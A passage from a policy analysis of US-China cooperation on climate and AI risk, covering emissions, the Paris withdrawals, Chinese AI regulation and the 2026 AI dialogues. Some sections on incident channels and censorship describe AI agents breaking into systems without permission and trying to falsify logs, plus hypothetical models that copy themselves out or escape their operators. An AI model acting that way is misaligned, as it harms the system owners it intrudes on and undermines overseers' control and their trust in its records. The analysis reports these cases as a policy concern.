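This growth has stopped China's emissions from rising, but they have hardly fallen yet. They fell by about 0.3 per cent in 2025 and by an estimated 0.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. They rose 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when more wind and solar power went to waste (Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*), and fell 3.1 per cent in the third. Part of the 2026 decline is due to the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which made oil scarce. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that China's oil emissions will fall 4.6 per cent over the year. Coal emissions are likely to rise slightly.

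China has promised to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute cut. Earlier targets mostly limited emissions per unit of economic output, so total emissions could grow with the economy. China has not said which year's emissions count as the peak, and experts told Carbon Brief that the target falls far short of what is needed to hold warming well below 2°C.

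The target also requires little beyond what China was already going to do. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) projects that existing policies and trends would cut emissions by 4 to 24 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, the target has little depth, and it has none across most of the projected range.

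The goal for wind and solar is similar. China aims for 3.6 billion kilowatts by 2035, which would require adding about 170 million kilowatts a year to October's total of 2.04 billion. It added roughly 305 million in the past year, so it could build at little more than half its present speed and still meet the goal. Chinese officials may prefer to promise what they are sure of delivering. They have reason to be cautious, because China can miss even its less ambitious targets. Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point* quotes Myllyvirta's estimate that emissions per unit of output fell by 12 per cent between 2020 and 2025, when the target was 18.

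### Is China cooperating or helping itself?

Most of the build-out looks like industrial and energy policy. Wang Yueyang (2026), reporting the wind and solar figures for China's state news agency, credited new energy with supporting the energy transition, securing supplies and attracting investment. Malay Mail's *China emissions edge lower, sparking hope of a climate turning point* (2026) reports that clean technologies drove over a third of China's economic growth in 2025. Electric cars also reduce the country's dependence on imported oil, an advantage the Hormuz crisis has made obvious.

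Coal is the best test of China's motive, because energy security and the climate call for different policies on it. In 2025 China added more coal power capacity than in any year for a decade, and proposals for new and revived plants reached a record. Officials worry that wind and solar will generate too little power in unfavorable weather. A government that put the climate first would probably have built fewer coal plants and spent more on storage and transmission. Still, the plants are running for fewer hours, so some of them serve as expensive backup, and the new capacity overstates the extra emissions.

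China and the United States have also cooperated to some extent. In November 2014 Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama jointly announced their countries' climate targets, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible. China has also stayed in the climate talks without the United States. In June 2026 its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, told a meeting in Brussels that the absence of some countries would not slow international work, according to the Thai news site RYT9. China co-hosted the meeting with the European Union and Canada. Staying in the talks requires little of China while its targets are easy to meet, so its participation is only modest evidence of willingness to cooperate.

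A solar panel installed for profit replaces as much coal as one installed out of concern for people in Bangladesh. The Global Carbon Project credits China with half of the emissions that the world avoids through renewables and electric vehicles, and Chinese factories have made both cheaper for everyone else. A commercial motive may even last longer than a charitable one, because companies and workers who profit from a policy will defend it.

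Predicting China's conduct in other areas requires knowing the motive behind its climate policy. If China builds solar panels because they are profitable and reduce its need for foreign oil, its record on solar power is poor evidence that it would give up something valuable for the common good. Its climate policy has mostly meant expanding an industry, but limits on frontier AI would require such a sacrifice because they would restrain an industry that Beijing wants to expand.

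### The United States and the Paris Agreement

The United States has released more than 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, nearly a quarter of the world's total, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). It is rich and democratic, with excellent climate scientists and a government capable of regulating power stations and cars. If either state capacity or democracy made states cooperate, the United States should be among the most reliable countries on climate.

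The United States has been one of the least reliable participants in climate agreements. The Senate unanimously approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries negotiate on climate, in 1992, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that imposed limits on rich countries alone or seriously harmed the American economy. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year and never ratified it. Senators of both parties did not want the country to bear costs that China would escape, which is the concern about relative gains that Grieco described.

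The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left in November 2020 under Donald Trump and rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026 (Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026)). The United States is the only country to have left. The other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*.

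In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the Framework Convention. Withdrawal takes a year, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) puts the exit in 2027, so in late 2026 the country is outside the Paris Agreement but still formally in the convention. The United States sent no official delegation to the annual climate talks in 2025 or 2026.

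Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies that the United States was leaving wasteful, badly run and in some cases a threat to American sovereignty. Complaints about waste might justify paying less, but they hardly explain leaving an agreement that let the United States choose its own target and carried no penalty for missing it. Trump's beliefs explain the decision better. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, quote him describing global warming as the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". He is refusing to pay to prevent a danger that he does not think exists. The withdrawal has the same result for other countries whatever the motive, but the remedy might differ, since better terms will not persuade a leader who rejects the problem.

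American emissions should nevertheless fall by 1.3 per cent in 2026, a slightly larger percentage than China's, mainly because coal use is dropping back after a spike in 2025. The United States has stopped trying to cut its emissions, and China's fell partly because of a war, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of either government's willingness to cooperate.

The American withdrawals show that democracies, like authoritarian states, can have the capacity to cooperate but be unwilling to. Nearly all other democracies stayed in, so the withdrawals do not show that democracies are worse partners. A country can also stay in without cooperating. China may miss a target and still be a member in good standing, and its partners would then have to check the emissions figures to learn that it had failed.

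### How long promises last

Changes of government make American promises especially hard to rely on. In December 2024 Biden's government pledged to cut emissions by 61 to 66 per cent from their 2005 level by 2035, a much more ambitious target than China's. A month later Trump took office and abandoned the pledge. Formal membership of the Paris Agreement also overstates American commitment. Because withdrawal is slow, the United States was a member for almost nine of the ten years after the agreement took effect in November 2016, but presidents who supported it held office for only a little over four of them.

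China has had the same ruling party throughout and the same leader since 2012, so its policy has been steadier than that of the United States. That is an advantage in a partner if the policy is good and the leader continues to support it, which matters because no court can hold him to his promises. Steady policy is also easier to maintain when the commitments require so little.

Senate approval does not guarantee that an American commitment will last. Trump is leaving both the Paris Agreement, which Obama and Biden each joined without a Senate vote, and the Framework Convention, which the Senate supported unanimously. The Montreal Protocol has attracted firmer support across parties. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve its latest amendment, which covers the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made the next generation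 of refrigerants and stood to lose foreign markets if the country stayed out.

The Democrats won the congressional elections of November 2026. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that their lawmakers went to that month's climate talks in Turkey promising a return to the Paris Agreement. They cannot make that decision while Trump is president. Rejoining took only 30 days under Biden, but Trump's successor may find it harder because the US is pulling out of the Framework Convention, and a country must belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement. Sengupta reports in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that experts disagree about whether a president could rejoin the convention alone or would need a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

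## China's domestic AI rules and stated positions on AI risk

China makes its AI companies register algorithms, test chatbots and label what their models produce. These rules are good evidence that the state can make the industry obey. Some outsiders also take them as a sign that Beijing would accept international limits on AI, but they are evidence of willingness to cooperate only if a government that did not care about other countries' safety would have been less likely to adopt them.

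### How the state controls AI companies

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the CAC within ten working days of launch. They also submit a security self-assessment.

China's rules for generative AI, which produces text or images, took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register the service. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests, in which the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

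Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users.

The newest rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate people. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares them with the earlier draft. Regulators narrowed the scope from all human-like AI to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and exempted tutoring bots and office assistants. They also dropped a requirement for a human to take over when, for example, a user talks of suicide, and replaced it with a looser duty to act. But they made the protections for children stricter.

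The CAC can order a company to change or suspend a service, and it often enforces its rules in short campaigns. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 items of content. Such campaigns can frighten a whole industry, but enforcement between them is uneven. Local governments may also protect AI companies that bring them growth and prestige. Officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry during the 2013–17 national clean-air drive by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

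### Which dangers do the rules address?

| Rules | In force since | Main dangers they address |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | March 2022 | Influence on public opinion, unfair treatment of users |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Forbidden political content, discrimination, misuse of personal data |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Rumours, fraud and fake images |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to children |

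The first two sets of rules are meant mainly to protect political stability, though they also protect consumers. None of the four deals mainly with catastrophic risk. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, presents the generative AI and labelling measures as responses to problems such as cyber attacks and deepfakes.

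The generative AI measures also exempt any model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could train a model that can help design a pathogen, use it internally or sell access to it only abroad, and never have to submit it for this assessment. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to control what Chinese citizens read, but it leaves much of what would worry a foreign government unassessed.

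Other legal changes have added little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a clause on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that official guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

China could still use the same controls against greater dangers. The CAC already knows which companies offer large models and can keep a chatbot off the market. It could add questions about nerve agents to a test that now covers politics, though testing whether a model would evade human control is much harder. The US federal government has fewer such controls. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release,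 and it rejected mandatory licensing. Neither country's domestic rules are strong evidence that it would accept limits for the sake of others.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

When the CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, some people in the AI safety movement hoped that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain the technology. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein (2023), a pseudonymous writer who lives in China, replied that regulating nuclear power at home is not a strong signal of readiness to reduce nuclear arms. Lao Mein thought that Beijing was worried about stability and wanted to win the AI race, and that a scientist would find it hard to recommend a treaty to the leadership while the United States was trying to cripple Chinese AI.

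Lao Mein was wrong to dismiss the draft as public relations, since a revised version became binding within months. But the nuclear comparison fits China's own record well. Its civil nuclear industry is, by most accounts, well regulated, and international inspectors visit some of its plants, but China refuses to negotiate limits on its growing arsenal. The Soviet Union did the reverse. It ran its reactors badly enough to cause Chernobyl, and signed the INF Treaty the next year. Any government wants to avoid a reactor accident among its own people, but its willingness to give up warheads depends largely on what it fears from its rivals.

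A commenter on the post objected that domestic nuclear regulation is "definitely a signal". This objection is stronger for AI, because the same model can answer customers' questions, write malicious software and perhaps escape its operators' control, whereas power stations and warheads are separate objects, usually under different ministries. If China made companies test their best models for dangerous abilities before using them, it would be regulating the same models that a treaty would limit.

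A labelling rule, by contrast, is very weak evidence that a government is willing to cooperate. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a government is willing to accept burdensome limits on AI for the common good, and that 90 per cent of willing governments and 85 per cent of unwilling ones would require labels on AI content. Learning that a government requires labels then raises the chance that it is willing from 10 per cent to only about 10.5 per cent.

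Suppose that 30 per cent of willing governments, but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones, would require independent experts to test their country's best models before release. Seeing this rule would raise the chance that a government is willing from 10 to 25 per cent. Not seeing it would lower the chance only to about 8 per cent, because most willing governments would not have adopted it either. On these invented figures, China's failure to adopt such a rule does not prove bad intentions.

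A domestic rule would be a costly signal only if it slowed an industry that Beijing wants to expand, and it should protect people outside China as well as inside. One candidate is a ban on publishing the weights of models that fail a test for biological or cyber risks. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can recall them once a company has published them. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing theirs, so China would lose influence and business under a ban. Foreigners could also check compliance fairly easily, since they would notice if a banned model appeared online.

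The rules on human-like services made companies give up young customers, but Beijing's aim was to protect Chinese children, not to prevent a catastrophe. Where it cared less about a risk, it relaxed the draft to make compliance easier. This suggests that Beijing will restrain AI companies when it takes a harm seriously, so it matters a good deal whether Chinese officials believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

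### What officials and developers have said about catastrophe

China's clearest official statement of concern about AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, published in September 2024. The first edition mentioned that people might lose control of AI. The second, a year later, made preventing this a guiding principle, and TC260 issued a third in September 2026. GCSP says the framework has a separate tier for advanced systems, with a threshold near 10²⁶ calculations in training.

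The framework does not bind companies, but TC260 can turn the framework's recommendations into technical standards, which regulators can then expect companies to meet. The CAC's tests for chatbots rely on a TC260 document in this way. The framework could therefore become the basis for binding rules on catastrophic risk, or it could remain advice.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a new group on AI safety standards met in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs come from bodies including a police ministry research institute. Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise one another's test results, which would be useful in an international agreement. The committee's priorities for 2026 included the safety of AI agents, which act with little supervision, alongside personal data and human-like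 services.

Chinese officials have also named specific AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a white paper that appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight the risk of AI helping people misuse chemicals. The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests the white paper's drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to China's leading role in an international workshop on AI and chemical safety. The newsletter's September 2026 headlines, listed on *AI Safety in China*, include a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks.

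The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities and research bodies that began work in February 2025 and calls itself China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its American and British counterparts, it did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. Some of its members run their own tests, though the quality of those tests is not always clear. CnAISDA also imposed no requirements on developers.

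Singer and colleagues thought the association's experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe. These experts include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. But the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. A government that joins for prestige may still end up listening to its experts, and Singer and colleagues saw a hint of this in a speech by Xi Jinping.

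In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included testing their models and setting up safety teams. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model may be becoming dangerous, and "red lines" that developers should never cross. GCSP says the laboratory's framework "requires" testing for extreme risks before release, but the laboratory imposes this requirement on itself and can amend the framework without breaking any law, as American companies can with theirs.

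These promises will be harder to keep as models improve. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. None of the four sets of binding rules described above would require a developer to hold back a model because of such results.

### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

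Singer and colleagues suggested judging the association's influence by how seriously China's leaders discussed frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and whether they made concrete commitments. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan calls for countries to assess risks, share information about threats and help poorer countries use AI. It is not binding on any country, including China, so safety received high-level attention but no concrete commitments.

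At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the organisation is independent of the United Nations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

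SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises the agreement. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Their priorities are to help developing countries build their AI industries and skills, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support the UN's work. These priorities do not include limits on dangerous models or inspections of laboratories.

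WAICO's membership also makes it a poor place to negotiate such limits. The 37 members that SESEC lists include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. China is the only member with companies close to the frontier, so a WAICO limit on frontier models would restrain almost no companies outside China.

China's parliament ratified the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that this reflected its "sincere willingness and firm commitment", according to the Chinese outlet Yicai. Ratification does reflect a commitment to creating the organisation, but China proposed WAICO, hosts it and expects to gain influence from it, and ratifying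 first did not require China to restrain its own industry.

China is also putting some resources into other countries through this diplomacy. It has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). People who take the courses will benefit, and some of their governments may later buy Chinese systems or adopt Chinese standards. WAICO's Council can also create a working group on catastrophic risk. If China used that group to accept foreign scrutiny of its laboratories, WAICO would be much better evidence of China's willingness to cooperate.

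### Is a catastrophe especially likely to start in China?

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of originating in China. They pointed to the government's push to lead the world in AI by 2030, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. They also noted that countries slightly behind in a technological race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up.

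Censorship is the strongest part of this case. Suppose an engineer in a Chinese laboratory finds that a model has copied itself to an outside server. She may hesitate to report it if doing so would embarrass the company's political patrons, and her managers may hesitate to tell Beijing. Wuhan's doctors faced similar pressure in the first weeks of COVID-19. By the time officials admitted the problem, the model might have spread to other countries.

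The rest of the argument is weaker. Drexel and Withers compared the drive for AI with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958–62, but China now has far more expertise and much better information. They also cited a 2022 Ipsos survey that found the Chinese public the most optimistic in the world about AI, but public optimism is little evidence of how carefully engineers work. A list of disasters leaves out industries that China has learned to run safely, such as nuclear power and, in recent decades, civil aviation. The risk also depends on who has the most capable models, and American companies lead.

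CNAS may be right about the danger, but its argument is mostly about whether China can prevent and report accidents. An accident-prone government may have more reason than others to want help, common standards and limits on racing. China's record of concealment is a reason to demand verification in any agreement, but it does not mean China would refuse one.

Analysts who see growing official concern about AI risk can point to a clear change since 2023, when Lao Mein found hardly any AI safety field in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records that one of the country's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. That April, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Over the next year and a half, warnings about loss of control over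 AI appeared in official frameworks and the regulator's statements. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that in July 2026 Xi again called for measures against AI risks.

The case is stronger because these warnings now come from people with power over companies as well as from scientists, and because they are about specific dangers. GCSP argues that Chinese and American officials increasingly worry about the same four dangers: cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Cooperation requires that shared belief. Some of the warnings were aimed at foreign audiences, but Xi's remarks to the Politburo and the work on technical standards were meant mainly for people inside China.

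Much of this evidence should be treated with caution because it comes through Concordia AI, which follows Chinese policy closely but also works to promote AI safety in China. Beijing has also continued to put growth first and has rejected a general slowdown. The documents are fairly good evidence that some senior officials take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but they do not show how much growth those officials would give up to prevent it.

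### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC's public registers list services and their providers but not the full results of safety tests. Outsiders cannot tell how often regulators reject a model because it is dangerous rather than politically unacceptable. They also know little about models that Chinese companies keep for internal use, and even less about military ones. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and still found CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government unclear.

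American companies also keep much of their testing private, but their employees can speak to journalists or Congress with less fear of prison. Unlike illegal CFC-11, an AI model that misbehaves inside a data centre may leave no trace abroad until it causes harm there. In September 2026 Chinese and American officials discussed an emergency mechanism for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

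## US-China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI on and off since 2023. Either government could take a call about an AI accident, so a lack of state capacity explains little about how far the talks have progressed. Both also regard AI as a source of military and commercial power, which makes cooperation on AI a harder test of willingness than cooperation on vaccines or refrigerant gases.

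### Statements under Biden

In November 2023 China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to work together on understanding the danger, but they did not agree to limit what any country could build. China was not part of a second agreement at the summit, on testing models before release, which Britain had reserved for countries it considered like-minded.

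Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. They did support each other's UN resolutions on AI that year, but neither resolution was binding.

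Biden and Xi went a little further in November 2024, when, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been published US policy since 2022, so Washington conceded nothing. The agreement was a slight shift for Beijing, which two months earlier had declined to endorse an international document on military AI that contained the same principle. Even so, few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. The statement did not cover AI systems that might tell a president whether missiles are incoming, and it included no way to check compliance.

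The United States then became the more reluctant party for a while. At a Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI that Donald Trump's government refused to sign. The declaration committed its signatories to so little that signing it was weak evidence of China's willingness to cooperate, but the refusal was fairly good evidence of Trump's dislike of international rules on AI.

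### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted "few major new deals" from the visit, while Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. Both could be right, because an agreement to talk is a minor deal that sometimes leads to a larger one.

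Chow also reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good selfish reason for the United States to take part, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say as little as possible.

Each side could believe that the other needed the talks more. Asia Times (2026) cited Chinese commentators who claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought that Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident the US was ahead. Governments that disagree this much about who is ahead may both hold out for better terms.

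China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They were far more senior than the officials who had met in Geneva. Attaching AI to the trade talks brings it to the attention of people close to both presidents, but also makes it easier for either side to use AI safety as a bargaining chip over tariffs.

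Xi paid a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House gave a similar account but called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua continued to use "AI". This difference in naming is harmless, but it is a reason to compare both governments' accounts when they discuss weapons.

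Beijing said on 28 September that it was ready to keep talking to Washington about AI, but insisted on a central role for the United Nations (Xinhua's Japanese service). At the summit earlier that month, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

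### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between them.

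Exchanging test methods would require a little more from both sides than earlier promises did. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen will itself contain dangerous information, and a government that shares its tests reveals which abilities it worries about. But the governments could meet Bessent's description by swapping documents that their companies have already published.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI,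 and that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Volný adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Bessent may have accurately described a real conversation, but Beijing has not publicly committed to what he described.

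The understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI also needs defining, since it could require a commander to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. An officer with ten seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Until they do, either army could continue its existing projects.

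The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a good subject, because a government that agreed to such requirements would have to impose them on its own companies.

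Military contacts have been easier to follow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington at the start of November. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because officials within the American administration disagree about it, so Beijing does not seem to be the main obstacle in this case.

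### How an incident channel would work

Demand for a US-China communication channel grew after AI agents began breaking into computer systems without their makers' permission. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it is not attacking.

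For a channel to work, governments must first hear about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but no federal law imposes a similar general duty. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. China's rule would probably cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but perhaps not a model that deceived its testers without damaging anything.

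The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, some alerts would come after the damage was done. Triolo's would give earlier warnings but many more of them, and officials who receive several trivial alerts a day may stop reading them carefully. The governments have not published a threshold or said what counts as an incident, so it is unclear whether a stolen model, for example, would qualify.

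Even with a clear threshold, a government has reasons to stay silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that sending an alert does it 2 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while staying silent does it 10 units of harm if the other side discovers the incident and mistakes it for an attack. The government should then send the alert only if it thinks the chance of being discovered and misunderstood is above 20 per cent. That chance might be 80 per cent for agents that have disabled a foreign hospital, but 5 per cent for a model that has escaped its operators' control inside a domestic data centre. The channel would therefore work best for accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway, much as the Soviet government told the world about Chernobyl but kept quiet about Sverdlovsk.

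Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would have to understand an alert at any hour and know which minister to contact. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staff also cannot help if their superiors order them not to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

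Protecting secrets may be the hardest part. An attacker would also claim that its agents entered a network by accident, so the government receiving that message will want evidence, such as records of the agents' instructions and actions. Those records could reveal how the model works or which unknown flaw in common software it exploited, and the rival could then use the flaw. The records may also be unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

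So far the two governments have an agreement to build the channel and only parts of the domestic reporting it needs. It would be unfair to read too much into the delay since September. The Cold War hotline took about ten weeks to install, but that work did not depend on settling definitions, such as what counted as a nuclear weapon.

### Chips, copying and the refusal to slow down

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres outside China. Washington had restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power on them in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury,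 which leads the talks on AI risk, therefore also helped tighten the restrictions that Beijing resents most.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and Beijing has ways to retaliate. It controls most of the world's supply of processed rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and in October it proposed its own export controls on advanced AI. Sky News Arabia reports that Washington has also warned businesses that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they comply with American export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations were not aimed at any country and accused Washington of double standards.

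American chip policy is less uniform than its critics in Beijing suggest. Trump's government allows Nvidia, the leading chip designer, to sell its H200 processors to China under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, Beijing is already preparing for a future where Washington can offer it less in exchange for restraint.

Export controls do not prove that the United States is unwilling to cooperate on safety. In some of the race models, a leader with a larger advantage can be more careful, so slowing a rival could reduce the danger, but only if the leader gives up some of its advantage to take more care. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that American laboratories should remain at the frontier. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said "whoever wins SI wins".

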